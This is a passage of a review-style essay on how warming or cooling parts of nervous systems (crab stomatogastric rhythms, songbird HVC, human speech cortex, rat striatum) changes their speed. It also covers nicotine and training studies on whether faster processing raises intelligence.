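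Later work has complicated the account of the two currents. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature*, used caesium to block most of I_h in 21 preparations and then warmed them from 11°C to 21°C. The Q10 of the rhythm's frequency fell from about 1.75 to about 1.35. The rhythm often slowed while the temperature was rising and sped up only once the temperature had settled.

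Without I_h, LP also fired earlier in the cycle. It started 29% of the way through at 11°C, compared with 40% normally, and warming moved it earlier still. I_h pushes LP to fire, so on the simple account losing it should have made LP fire later. Schapiro and colleagues say the reason remains unclear. I_h evidently helps to keep the circuit working properly as it warms, but nobody has fully worked out how.

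In a follow-up test, the researchers kept I_h blocked and used a second drug to cut off the signals that LP sends back to the pacemaker. The rhythm then sped up with warming about as much as in an untreated preparation. Feedback from LP had therefore been the bottleneck, holding back a pacemaker that could go faster. The researchers would have overestimated how much the circuit could speed up with I_h blocked if they had looked only at the pacemaker.

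### Why equal gating rates are not a uniform speed-up

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a neuron that works at one temperature will automatically work at others. They built 1,270 models of a pacemaker neuron. The models had different mixtures of conductances, but all fired regular bursts at 23.5°C. They set the Q10 of the *gating rates* (the rates at which channels open and close) to 2 and ran every model at temperatures down to 7°C.

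As the temperature rose, 60.5% of the models sped up steadily and burst at every temperature. The other 39.5% failed to burst at some temperatures or slowed down over at least part of the range. Only about 41% of all the models both sped up steadily and kept a roughly constant *duty cycle*, the share of each cycle that the neuron spends firing.

This might look like evidence against the idea that a system keeps its behaviour when all its rates rise together, since every gating rate had the same Q10. But gating rates are only some of the rates in a neuron. In simplified form, such a model has two kinds of equation:

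C dV/dt = −Σ g a (V − E)

da/dt = (a∞(V) − a)/τ

The upper equation gives the change in the cell's voltage V. It adds up the currents through each type of channel, where g is the *maximal conductance* (the conductance with every channel open), a is the fraction of channels open, E is the voltage at which that current reverses, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The lower equation describes the gating, in which the fraction of open channels moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, a∞(V), and τ sets how long this takes.

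To make the whole cell run k times as fast, a modeller has to divide every τ by k and multiply every g by k. Tang and colleagues changed only the gating. The channels in their models opened and closed about three times as fast at 23.5°C as at 7°C, but the maximal conductances stayed the same, so a given set of open channels changed the voltage no faster than before. The 39.5% measures how often this kind of partial speed-up disrupts a neuron that nobody has selected to withstand one. In the living LP neuron, as the table shows, the conductances also rise with temperature.

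Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, made the comparison directly in a simpler model of the pacemaker. When they gave the model's conductances and gating rate the same Q10, warming changed only its speed. The voltage traced the same curve in less time, and the model kept oscillating at every temperature. When they gave gating a higher Q10 than the conductances, which is closer to what biologists measure in real channels, the oscillations shrank as the temperature rose and then stopped.

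This model oscillates only because its outward current responds late to a rise in voltage. If the channels speed up and the voltage doesn't, that delay shrinks until the current cancels each rise almost as soon as it begins. The classic model of the squid's giant axon has a similar weakness. *An open-source framework for predicting ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) shows that it stops firing when its gating rates rise about 29-fold, to their value at body temperature.

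Speeding up one part can slow the whole down. Some of Tang and colleagues' model neurons burst less often as their channels became faster. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes the opposite mismatch, in pairs of neurons that inhibit each other. When certain conductances doubled with every 10°C of warming but the gating rates did not change, one type of pair slowed down and another kept the same frequency. A slowdown like this cannot happen in Schweickert's critical path networks or under Amdahl's law. In a neuron, the processes affect one another, and a stronger current can prolong a burst or a silence.

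### The same rhythm by different means

A whole circuit is harder to keep working as the temperature changes than a single cell. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built models of the full pyloric network that would keep their phases from 10°C to 25°C. Each model needed 31 maximal conductances and 24 Q10s. Choosing these values at random had almost no chance of working, so the researchers used a search program that kept the best candidates and varied them over many generations. It found 36 networks that worked, and each set of conductances had several suitable sets of Q10s. Many combinations therefore work, but far more fail.

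Real crabs also produce the same rhythm with different conductances. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, a given conductance can vary two- to sixfold from one animal to the next. Alonso and Marder infer that evolution must have found biological rules that lead each crab to a workable combination of conductances. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to speed up the parts of a brain by different amounts, because they would have to find such a combination without evolution's help.

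Their models also suggest that warming changes how a circuit produces its rhythm, as well as how fast it runs. In one model neuron, I_A played a large part in ending each burst at 10°C. As the temperature rose, its contribution shrank and another potassium current took over, though the neuron's output looked much the same throughout. Removing a current made the change obvious. In one network, deleting I_A wrecked the rhythm at 10°C but disrupted it much less at 25°C.

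These warmed networks kept their outward pattern while the causes behind it shifted, whereas a uniform speed-up would leave those causes the same. So normal behaviour after a partial speed-up would not be enough to show that a brain had kept its functional organisation, on which Chalmers thinks the mind depends.

### Where the rhythm breaks down

The crab's tolerance for heat has limits. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019), in *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, slowly heated the water around living crabs while optical sensors on their shells tracked heart and stomach movements. Both rhythms sped up with a Q10 of about 2. On average, the pyloric rhythm became irregular and slowed at 19.1°C, and the heartbeat did the same at 25.0°C. The heart recovered if the researchers cooled the water in time, but further heating killed the crab. The species may encounter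 both temperatures in shallow water during a New England summer.

In a dish, the pyloric rhythm usually survives to at least 23°C. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*, show a preparation whose rhythm collapsed at 31°C and came back when they cooled the ganglion back to 11°C. Such recoveries suggest that the heat had upset the balance among the cell's processes without permanently damaging them. Rinberg and colleagues found the same variety in pacemakers isolated from the rest of the circuit. Of 14 pacemakers, seven had stopped by 31°C, three kept speeding up all the way, and four levelled off or slowed. Their models could reproduce this variety with changes of no more than 7.5% in the conductances. The resulting models behaved almost identically at 11°C but very differently when hot.

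The temperatures at which the rhythm fails can change. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, when the water off New England was 6–8°C warmer than normal, Marder and colleagues recorded a rhythm of almost seven cycles a second at 35°C, and it did not collapse until 36–37°C. In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023) compared Asian shore crabs kept at 25°C for at least two months with crabs kept at 15°C. The rhythm failed at about 37°C in the warmer group and 32°C in the cooler one, but the warmer group's rhythm also failed sooner in the cold, at 4.0°C instead of 1.6°C. In these crabs, at least, months of warmth shifted the working range upwards rather than simply widening it.

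Stein and colleagues' results also limit how far one can generalise from the Jonah crab. They studied the Asian shore crab and the European green crab, whose rhythms stayed regular over a range of about 30°C. In both species, the neurons kept firing in the usual order as the temperature changed, but at different points in the cycle. In the Asian shore crab, the rhythm was slower at 28°C than at 21°C. So a crab's stomach may not need the precise timing that Tang and colleagues found, and a circuit can remain orderly as it warms without speeding up.

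Even within one ganglion, circuits differ in the temperatures they tolerate. The neurons that drive the crab's chewing produce a slower rhythm, the *gastric mill rhythm*, with a cycle of roughly 6 to 10 seconds. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, started this rhythm by stimulating a sensory pathway. The chewing and filtering circuits influence each other, and from 7°C to 21°C both rhythms sped up with Q10s of about 2 in most preparations. They also stayed coordinated, with one chewing cycle still tending to last a whole number of filtering cycles, although this link was weaker at higher temperatures.

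*Neuromodulation to the Rescue* reports a much more fragile version of the chewing rhythm. In ten preparations, the experimenters evoked it by steadily stimulating a single neuron that projects to the ganglion. Warming the ganglion from 10°C to 13°C stopped the rhythm, and cooling it again brought the rhythm back. Additional chemical signals from outside the circuit could also restore it. According to *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, the filtering rhythm depends on a good balance of conductances in its pacemaker, while the chewing rhythm mainly needs outside signals to keep its neurons firing and its synapses strong enough. Someone who warmed the chewing circuit without its usual chemical signals would conclude that it could hardly be sped up.

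These failures support Myers's claim that a living nervous system cannot simply be sped up. They are much weaker evidence against a faster emulation, because heat changes the relative speeds of a cell's processes and a faster computer does not. Rinberg and colleagues' model with a single shared Q10 had no upper limit. The crab's successes suggest that partial speed-ups are more workable than Myers's argument implies, at least where evolution has had a long time to fit the parts together.

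### From a stomach to a mind

A faster rhythm in the ganglion does not necessarily make the stomach move faster. Crab muscles contract less strongly in the heat, and Marder and colleagues note that the pyloric muscles follow their nerves more reliably when the rhythm stays below two cycles a second. The preparations that Tang and colleagues warmed reached 2.9 cycles a second. If a living crab's muscles could not keep up with such a rhythm, they would keep the animal from filtering its food four times as fast. At high temperatures, the rhythm is slower in living crabs than in ganglia in a dish, possibly because signals from the stomach restrain it.

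The pyloric circuit's task is also easy to preserve, because the circuit repeats a short pattern and biologists count it as working if the bursts keep coming in the right order. It doesn't have to solve a problem, so the warming experiments can't show whether faster neurons would make an animal more intelligent. In Alonso and Marder's models, the pattern of spikes within each burst changed with temperature even though the bursts kept their average phases. These differences may not matter in a stomach, but in a brain whose synapses change with the timing of spikes, they might alter what the animal remembers.

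## Cooling one nucleus in a songbird's brain

Warming a crab's ganglion changes the speed of every cell in it. Biologists can cool or warm one small region of a living brain while its neighbours stay at nearly their usual temperature, which comes closer to changing the speed of a single part of a mind. They have done this most thoroughly in songbirds, because a songbird repeats a long, complicated song with almost exactly the same timing.

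An adult male zebra finch sings a *motif* lasting between half a second and a second, and repeats it several times. The motif consists of syllables about 100 ms long, separated by short gaps in which the bird usually takes a breath. Within a syllable, the sound can change in as little as 10 ms. All these durations vary by only about 1% from one performance to the next, so even a small change in tempo is easy to detect.

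The main pathway for song starts in *HVC* (the letters are its full name), a *nucleus*, or cluster of neurons, in the forebrain. HVC sends signals to a second forebrain nucleus, *RA*. RA sends signals to the motor neurons that control the muscles of the syrinx, the bird's vocal organ, and to the centres that control breathing. Other connections lead back up from the brainstem to HVC, some through a nucleus in the thalamus called *Uva*.

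### Slowing HVC and slowing RA

In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) cooled HVC with a Peltier device, which pumps heat from one side to the other when current runs through it. The 0.7-gram device sat on the bird's head, with two small gold pads resting on the membrane above the left and right HVC. It could cool HVC by several degrees while changing RA's temperature by at most 0.5°C, and the bird could still sing.

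They reasoned that if the timing of the song depends on a particular nucleus, cooling that nucleus should slow the song. If one nucleus timed the syllables and another timed the details within them, cooling either one would stretch only some features of the song.

Cooling HVC slowed the song in all ten finches, lengthening their motifs by 16.9% to 44.9%. On average, the motif stretched by about 2.8% per degree of cooling, and the other durations stretched by similar amounts.

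| Duration measured | Average stretch per 1°C of cooling |
|---|---|
| Details within a syllable | 2.9% |
| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.1% |
| Silent gap between syllables | 3.7% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.2% |

The cooled birds sang much the same notes at a slower tempo, largely without the drop in pitch that comes from playing a record too slowly.

To cool RA, which lies deeper, Long and Fee implanted gold probes in four other finches. The tissue near the probes cooled by up to 10°C, and the song slowed slightly. But the probes also cooled HVC about 30% as much as RA, which was enough to explain the slowing. After correcting for it, Long and Fee found no effect of RA's temperature on the timing of the song.

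The cold did affect RA. In anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10°C cut its neurons' spontaneous firing rate to about 40% of normal, but the neurons still responded to bursts of input from HVC about as often as before.

### How one part can set the pace

Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires a single burst, about 6 ms long, at one particular moment in the motif. Different neurons fire at different moments. Long and Fee suggest that these neurons set one another off in sequence, and that each burst drives RA's activity at that moment. Cooling would then slightly delay each step in the sequence, and the delays would add up.

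Suppose a motif consists of 100 such links of 6 ms each, for a total of 600 ms, and RA takes 5 ms to pass on each command. If cold lengthens each link to 7 ms, the motif lasts 700 ms. If cold instead doubles RA's delay to 10 ms, every sound comes 5 ms later, but the intervals between sounds stay the same, so the motif still lasts 600 ms.

HVC is therefore a *pace-setting part*, meaning one whose speed sets the tempo of the whole. RA is just as necessary for the song, because every command passes through it. In the made-up example, both nuclei lie on the critical path from the first burst to the last sound, but that path includes 100 links in HVC and only one delay in RA. Making RA infinitely fast would bring the last sound forward by only 5 ms, whereas doubling HVC's speed would halve the length of the motif, if the rest of the bird could keep up.

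Long and Fee suggest that the syrinx and its motor neurons may respond to commands within about 10 to 20 ms. If HVC ran ten times faster, a whole syllable would have to fit into 10 ms, and the vocal muscles would probably blur it and become the bottleneck.

Goldin and Mindlin (2017), in *Temperature manipulation of neuronal dynamics in a forebrain motor control nucleus*, recorded from HVC neurons in 11 anaesthetised canaries while cooling HVC by up to 9°C. The neurons fired less often, and each spike lasted longer. In the researchers' computer models of these cells, a cold neuron also took longer to respond to a signal from another neuron, which is the kind of delay the domino account requires.

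A finch has an HVC on each side of its brain, so Long and Fee could also make the two run at different speeds by cooling only one. In four finches, this slowed the song less than cooling both did, and the song stayed intact. If the two sides synchronised only at the start of each motif, they should have been more than a syllable apart by the end, which would have spoiled the song. Some parts of the song stretched only when the left side was cold, and others only when the right side was. Control of timing apparently switches between the two sides, and Long and Fee suggest that connections back from the brainstem resynchronise them at each syllable. So parts running at different speeds need not drift further and further apart if the faster one regularly waits for the slower one.

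### A faster song for a female

Most of these experiments slow a part down, which can have a much larger effect than speeding it up. But male finches naturally sing faster when they sing to a female. In *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, Aronov and Fee (2012) measured the brain temperature of eight males and found that it rose about 0.9°C within two minutes of a female's arrival. Singing alone did not warm their brains.

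The first songs to the female were no faster than usual. The tempo then rose over the next few minutes, closely following the temperature, and motifs became about 3.2% shorter for each degree of warming. When Aronov and Fee subtracted the effect of temperature, about 90% of the difference in tempo between courtship and solitary songs disappeared. But the pitch of the notes became more consistent as soon as the female appeared, before the brain had warmed. This makes it less likely that excitement drove both the temperature and the tempo.

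The warming probably extended throughout the brain, since Aronov and Fee found nearly the same rise in a region outside the song system. It changed the song's tempo by about 3.2% per degree, compared with about 2.8% for changing the temperature of HVC alone. If other regions also held back the song, the difference should be much larger. The uncertainties leave room for a modest contribution from elsewhere, but speeding up HVC alone may speed up a finch's song nearly as much as speeding up the whole brain.

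Neither could make the song much faster. Warming by 10°C more than doubled the speed of the crab's stomach rhythm, but it would speed up the finch's song by only about a third. At 3% per degree, doubling the song's tempo would take more than 20°C of warming, and the finch's brain is normally at about 40°C already.

### When the song breaks apart

Breathing is harder for HVC to control, because the brainstem can produce a breathing rhythm without it. Andalman, Foerster and Fee (2011), in *Control of Vocal and Respiratory Patterns in Birdsong*, recorded the air pressure inside singing finches while cooling HVC. The out-breaths that carry the syllables stretched evenly. Most in-breaths stretched mainly towards the end, and some looked like ordinary in-breaths that stopped later. HVC may set when an in-breath starts and stops, while brainstem circuits, still at their normal temperature, shape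 the breath in between.

In canaries, this mixture of a slow part and a normal one can break syllables apart as well as stretch them. Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, cooled HVC in seven canaries. Cooling by up to about 5°C stretched the syllables in all seven, as it does in finches. Further cooling broke many syllables in four of the birds into shorter pieces, and the original syllables returned when HVC warmed up. The other three canaries showed no breaking, but the researchers had not cooled them by more than 5°C.

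They had predicted this with a simple model. A canary often repeats the same syllable many times in a row, and they assumed that HVC sends out a regular signal while the bird does this. The signal drives a network that controls the pressure of the bird's breath. This network has one group of neurons that excites and one that inhibits, and because the two groups take time to act on each other, the network has a rhythm of its own.

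When one rhythm drives another, the two can *lock*, or settle into a fixed ratio. With 2:1 locking, the breathing network produces one pulse of pressure for every two signals from HVC, and with 1:1 locking it produces one for every signal. As a rough illustration, a network that needs 60 ms to recover after each pulse will miss every other signal if they come 50 ms apart, but can respond to all of them if they come 65 ms apart.

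In one simulation, HVC sent 25 signals a second and the network produced 12.5 pulses a second. Slowing HVC to 20 signals a second reduced the network's output to 10 pulses a second, and each pulse became longer. But when HVC slowed to 14 signals a second, the network switched to producing one pulse per signal (1:1 locking), so it produced 14 pulses a second, more than at the start.

One syllable of a canary known as bird 31 changed in the same way. The interval between HVC's signals in the table is inferred from the length of the syllables, because Goldin and colleagues did not record from HVC while the birds sang.

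| Cooling of HVC | Inferred interval between signals | Locking | Length of syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49 ms | 2:1 | 98 ms |
| 2.6°C | 52 ms | 2:1 | 104 ms |
| 4.7°C | 56 ms | 2:1 | 112 ms |
| 5.4°C | 62 ms | both | 124 ms and 62 ms |
| 6.6°C | 68 ms | 1:1 | 68 ms |
| 7.5°C | 70 ms | 1:1 | 70 ms |

In the coldest condition, HVC's signals were apparently over 40% further apart than normal, yet the syllables were shorter. Rewarming HVC sped it up again, but the bird went back to longer syllables, at about 10 a second instead of 14, so speeding up the part that drives a rhythm can slow the rhythm down.

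Different syllables in the same song broke at different temperatures, and some never broke. In a second canary, a long syllable of rapid pulses on a single out-breath broke into an irregular mixture of pieces. The model can also produce this kind of mixture, because at some signal rates the network has two stable patterns and can end up in either.

In the model, the song's pattern depends on the ratio of the interval between HVC's signals to the time the breathing network needs to respond. If cold had slowed both by the same factor, the locking would have stayed at 2:1 and the syllables would have kept stretching. The syllables broke because only HVC's signals had slowed. This is a clear case of the disruption Myers expected from changing the speed of only some parts of a brain, although the song tolerated a slowing of roughly a third before the syllables broke.

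### Whether HVC keeps time alone

Goldin and colleagues think the same explanation may apply to finches. Long and Fee may have seen even stretching because the locking had not yet broken, in which case their result would not show that HVC alone determines all the timing. But Andalman and colleagues cooled one finch's HVC by 8.5°C, well past the point at which the canaries' syllables broke, and reported longer breaths and syllables but no breaking. Zebra finches may differ from canaries, or their song may break only at even lower temperatures.

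Alonso, Trevisan and colleagues (2015), in *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria*, go further and propose that no single nucleus controls the song. In their model, a burst of activity starts in the brainstem and goes directly to the neurons that control breathing out. A copy of the burst travels up through Uva to HVC and RA, then back down to the same neurons, arriving about when it is needed. The model reproduces the main pressure patterns of canary song.

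If the song does depend on signals going round such a loop, every nucleus in the loop could help set the pace, because a delay anywhere would add up with each circuit. Long and Fee argued that if the signals went round for every burst in HVC, cooling RA should have slowed the song, and it did not. The signals might still go round less often, perhaps once per syllable. Goldin and Mindlin mention a later experiment in which cooling Uva in zebra finches indicated that a wider network shares control of the timing. So HVC is the best example in these experiments of a part that sets the pace, but it probably does not work alone.

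### Cooling the brain during speech

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations to check which areas are needed for speech. Long, Katlowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Segregation of Cortical Regions Underlying Speech Timing and Articulation*, cooled 42 places on the brains of 16 such patients, who were having surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. During the cooling, the patients recited the days from Monday to Friday or counted, for example from 21 to 25. The cooling lasted about four minutes on average, and the researchers estimate that it lowered the temperature by 6.6°C at a depth of 4 mm.

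Cooling Broca's region, a speech area on the left side of the brain, mostly changed the timing of words, while cooling the nearby motor cortex, which controls the speech muscles, mostly made words less clear. One patient temporarily stopped speaking altogether. Like RA, the motor cortex therefore has less influence on tempo. But people seem to need it at its normal temperature to speak clearly, whereas cooling RA hardly affected a finch's song.

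Even the effects on timing were less regular than in birds. Long and colleagues analysed the timing at 39 of the places. Cooling stretched some part of the speech at ten of them, compressed it at six and had no significant effect at 24 (the published counts add up to 40, not 39). When individual speech sounds changed in length, vowels changed more than consonants. Cold should slow the neurons beneath the probe, so the six compressions are hard to explain if each region just sets part of the tempo. They would make more sense if some of the cooled neurons normally slow speech down.

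### Speeding up a rat's sense of time

Singing faster does not mean that a finch is making better decisions. Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing thought in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, because their rats had to make a judgment. Each rat heard two tones and had to decide whether the interval between them was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. It answered by poking its nose into one of two ports, and got water if it was correct.

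The researchers changed the temperature of the *striatum*, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. During an interval, neurons there fire in a regular sequence, and a rat seems to judge how much time has passed by how far the sequence has progressed. If the sequence ran 10% too fast, after 1.38 seconds it would have reached the point it normally reaches at about 1.52 seconds, and the rat would answer "long".

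Cooling the striatum made all 11 rats more likely to answer "short", and stronger cooling had a larger effect. Monteiro and colleagues also warmed it by about 1.5°C in six of the rats, which made them more likely to answer "long". In four other rats, changing the temperature of the motor cortex above the striatum had a much smaller effect. In anaesthetised rats, warming the striatum sped up its patterns of activity and cooling slowed them. The researchers did not record those patterns while warming or cooling the striatum during the task, so the link between the two results is indirect, though strong.

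Warming the striatum sped up one process involved in the rats' decisions, but it did not make them better at the task. They had learned the boundary between short and long intervals with a striatum running at its usual speed. When it ran faster, they more often mistook a 1.38-second interval for a long one, but also more often recognised a 1.62-second interval as long. Ranum's operating system has the same problem when its clock speeds up but its disk drive does not. The rats might have learned to correct for a permanently faster striatum, but the temperature changed every three minutes.

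Warming the striatum also did not significantly shorten the time the rats took to start moving or to reach a port. On average, they moved slightly more slowly when the striatum was either warmer or colder than normal, even though warming and cooling shifted their sense of time in opposite directions.

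## Raising people's processing speed with nicotine and with training

Psychologists have tried to speed up healthy people with gentler methods than warming the brain, mainly nicotine and practice. They had some reason to expect a better result than in the rats, because quick people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. If speed raises their scores, making a person faster should also make them more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate concepts, but greater speed could still cause greater intelligence.

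### How closely speed and intelligence go together

Tests of processing speed use tasks that almost anyone could complete without mistakes given enough time. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed the scores of 1,176 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans and test results. On a test of simple visual comparisons, speed correlated at 0.25 with general intelligence (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). On a test in which people sorted pictures by a changing rule, the correlation was 0.43, but that test also measures mental flexibility.

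Other recent figures are similar. In *The Construct Validity of Intellect and Openness as Distinct Aspects of Personality* (2023), IQ scores explain about 14% of the variation in people's average reaction time on a task with numbers (a correlation of about 0.37) and 7% on a task with tones (about 0.26). The link seems to get stronger as the speed task gets more complex, according to *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023). Psychologists still disagree about how strong the link is and how much it explains.

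Brain responses show the same pattern. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and each picture or sound that a person notices produces a series of peaks in the recording. These peaks tend to come earlier in more intelligent people. In the conference talk *Faster equals smarter?*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues said the link is strongest for peaks that accompany higher-order processes, such as passing information from working memory into storage.

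The correlation might exist because speed helps people to reason. Someone who works through a puzzle quickly can combine its pieces before the first one fades from memory. Time limits might also explain part of the correlation, since many of the tests have them and they reward speed. They can't explain all of it, because many studies have found that quick people also do better on reasoning tests without a time limit, according to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023).

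A third possibility is that some feature of the brain makes a person both quick and good at reasoning. Schirner and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from research on mortality, in which reaction time predicted death better than any risk factor except smoking and accounted for two-thirds of the link between intelligence and death. Slow reactions are unlikely to cause that many deaths directly, so reaction time probably reflects the general condition of the body, which could affect test scores too.

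An experiment can help separate these explanations because it can change a person's speed without changing the rest of the brain's structure. Suppose the correlation between speed and IQ is 0.3. If it arises entirely because speed raises intelligence, speeding someone up by one standard deviation should add 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 IQ points, since IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. If it arises entirely from a common cause, the same speed-up should add nothing. This gives only a rough idea of how large an effect to look for, because differences between people need not match changes within one person.

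### Faster reactions on nicotine

*Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) is the published report of the study in that talk. The researchers gave 47 people nicotine through the skin in one condition and a placebo in the other. The study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people testing them knew which they had received. The researchers compared each person with himself or herself, so lasting differences between people's brains could not explain the result.

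They measured speed with the Sternberg memory scanning task, in which a person memorises a short list, sees an item and decides whether it was on the list. They recorded reaction times and the timing of the *P3*, an EEG peak that usually appears at least 300 ms after a stimulus that a person has to evaluate. Participants also took intelligence tests. The table gives the results from the talk. In the table, ω² (omega squared) estimates the share of the variation in scores that the drug accounts for.

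| Measure | F(1,43) | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| Timing of the P3 | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test scores | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

Nicotine made people's reactions significantly faster and their P3 peaks significantly earlier. Its effect on intelligence scores was not significant at the usual threshold of p < .05. Schubert and colleagues concluded that their results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both.

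That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The difference in intelligence scores was nearly four-fifths as large as the difference in reaction time, relative to how much people's scores varied from one condition to the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on intelligence scores, calculated from the F value, includes both zero and effects more than one and a half times as large as the one on reaction time. The study therefore leaves open whether nicotine had no effect on intelligence scores or one as large as its effect on speed.

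An F value also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell on nicotine. If they rose, the result slightly favours the theory that Schubert and colleagues reject. If they fell, nicotine may have made people faster and slightly worse at solving problems, which would be much better evidence for Schubert and colleagues' conclusion.

Even if speed does cause intelligence, a study of this size would probably have missed the effect. If nicotine sped people up by a third of a standard deviation, the predicted gain would be only 1.5 IQ points. A person's score often changes by several points from one sitting to the next. If those changes have a standard deviation of 7 points, an experiment with 47 people would find a significant gain only about three times in ten. Finding one eight times in ten would take about 170 people.

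Another problem is that nicotine reaches the whole brain, so it is unlikely to change only one mental process at a time, as Schweickert's condition requires. It could make a person faster but also more restless, so that one effect hides the other. Still, this is the right kind of experiment, and a larger one that sped people up more would be much more informative than another correlational study.

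### Smokers and non-smokers

*Smoking and Raven IQ* reports an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Participants scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, in a session in which they smoked than in one in which they didn't. The researchers had expected this because nicotine seemed to improve several measures of speed that correlate with IQ.

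But people know whether they are smoking, and may try harder if they expect a cigarette to help. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed*, partly addressed this by adding a condition in which people only pretended to smoke. They measured *inspection time*, which is how long a person needs to see a simple picture to judge it correctly. It was shorter after a real cigarette than after a sham one or none. This is better evidence that nicotine itself speeds up perception, but inspection time is not a test of reasoning.

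A more serious difficulty is that a regular smoker who goes without cigarettes may do badly because withdrawal makes her irritable and distracted, and a cigarette then only brings her back to normal. Tobacco in Australia's *Cognitive effects* gives this explanation for improvements in smokers who use e-cigarettes after a period without tobacco. It also cites a review that found no consistent effect of nicotine on cognitive performance. If withdrawal explains the higher Raven scores, they show that smokers think less well without nicotine, but they show little about speed.

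Testing non-smokers avoids the problem. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes how a University of Copenhagen researcher tested 24 non-smokers twice. She argued that earlier studies had made nicotine look better than it was by rewarding people for answering quickly. When she measured accuracy and excluded movement speed, she found that those on nicotine did worse.

Her result points to an ambiguity in any study of reaction times. People can respond sooner because each mental step takes less time, or because they settle for less evidence before answering. Only the first is a gain in processing speed. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, the earlier P3 peaks suggest that some of the processing before the response was faster, but people may also have settled for less evidence.

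### The ACTIVE trial

Practice can have a much larger effect than nicotine, at least on the tasks people practise. The largest experiment is the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly). In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six American cities recruited 2,802 people aged 65 to 94 and randomly assigned them to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to no training. Each trained group had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

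In the speed sessions, people had to identify and locate objects that appeared briefly on a computer screen. As people improved, the objects appeared for less time, or the computer added distractions and a second task. The reasoning group learned strategies for finding the pattern in a series of letters or numbers. The memory group learned techniques for remembering lists and stories.

The table shows how much more each group improved than the untrained group, immediately after training. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Positive numbers mean improvement.

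| Training | Speed tests | Reasoning tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.46 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Memory | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 |

Each kind of training improved only the ability people practised. Speed training raised scores on the speed tests by 1.46 standard deviations, and 87% of the people who received it improved by more than the tests' margin of error, compared with 31% of those without training. If speed caused intelligence and the two had a correlation of 0.3, that gain should have raised reasoning by about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial had enough people to detect an effect half that size, but it found no effect on reasoning.

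This is much stronger evidence than the nicotine study, but a defender of the causal theory could reasonably reply that people may have become very good at one task without becoming faster in general. The speed tests used the same kind of task as the training, which was spotting and locating objects in a brief display.

The trial's other results support this reply. Over the first two years, speed training made almost no difference to how quickly people looked up telephone numbers, found food on a crowded shelf, counted change or reacted to traffic signs. Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014), in *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial on Cognition*, found that after ten years the speed-trained group still had an advantage of 0.66 on the speed tests, but none on the timed everyday tasks. If the training did not make people generally faster, the trial could not show whether general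 speed makes people more intelligent.

The results of later "booster" sessions fit the causal theory better. Eleven months after the original training, a randomly chosen subset of the people who had completed most of it received up to four extra sessions. Soon afterwards, people given speed boosters were slightly faster at the everyday tasks (by 0.15) and slightly better at reasoning (by 0.13) than speed-trained people without boosters. A year later, both differences had shrunk and were no longer significant. With so many tests and groups, a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

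Other studies of speed training have found somewhat wider benefits. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Training*, middle-aged and older adults who practised a visual speed task also improved on tests such as matching symbols to digits and reading colour words aloud. The effect sizes were mostly between 0.2 and 0.35. These are timed tests with easy questions, so the gains suggest that people became faster at more than the training task, but not that they reasoned better. *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019), a summary of research on the ACTIVE participants, acknowledges that cognitive training seldom improves abilities that people haven't practised.

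### Daily life and dementia after speed training

After ten years, all three trained groups in ACTIVE reported less difficulty than the untrained group with everyday tasks such as cooking, shopping and handling money. The benefit was largest for memory training (an effect size of 0.48, against 0.36 for speed training), even though the memory group's advantage on memory tests had disappeared. When researchers watched participants perform everyday tasks, they found no benefit from any of the training. Perhaps people who had attended classes felt more capable, or were more willing to say they were. By the ten-year follow-up, the trial had also lost more than half its participants, many of whom had died.

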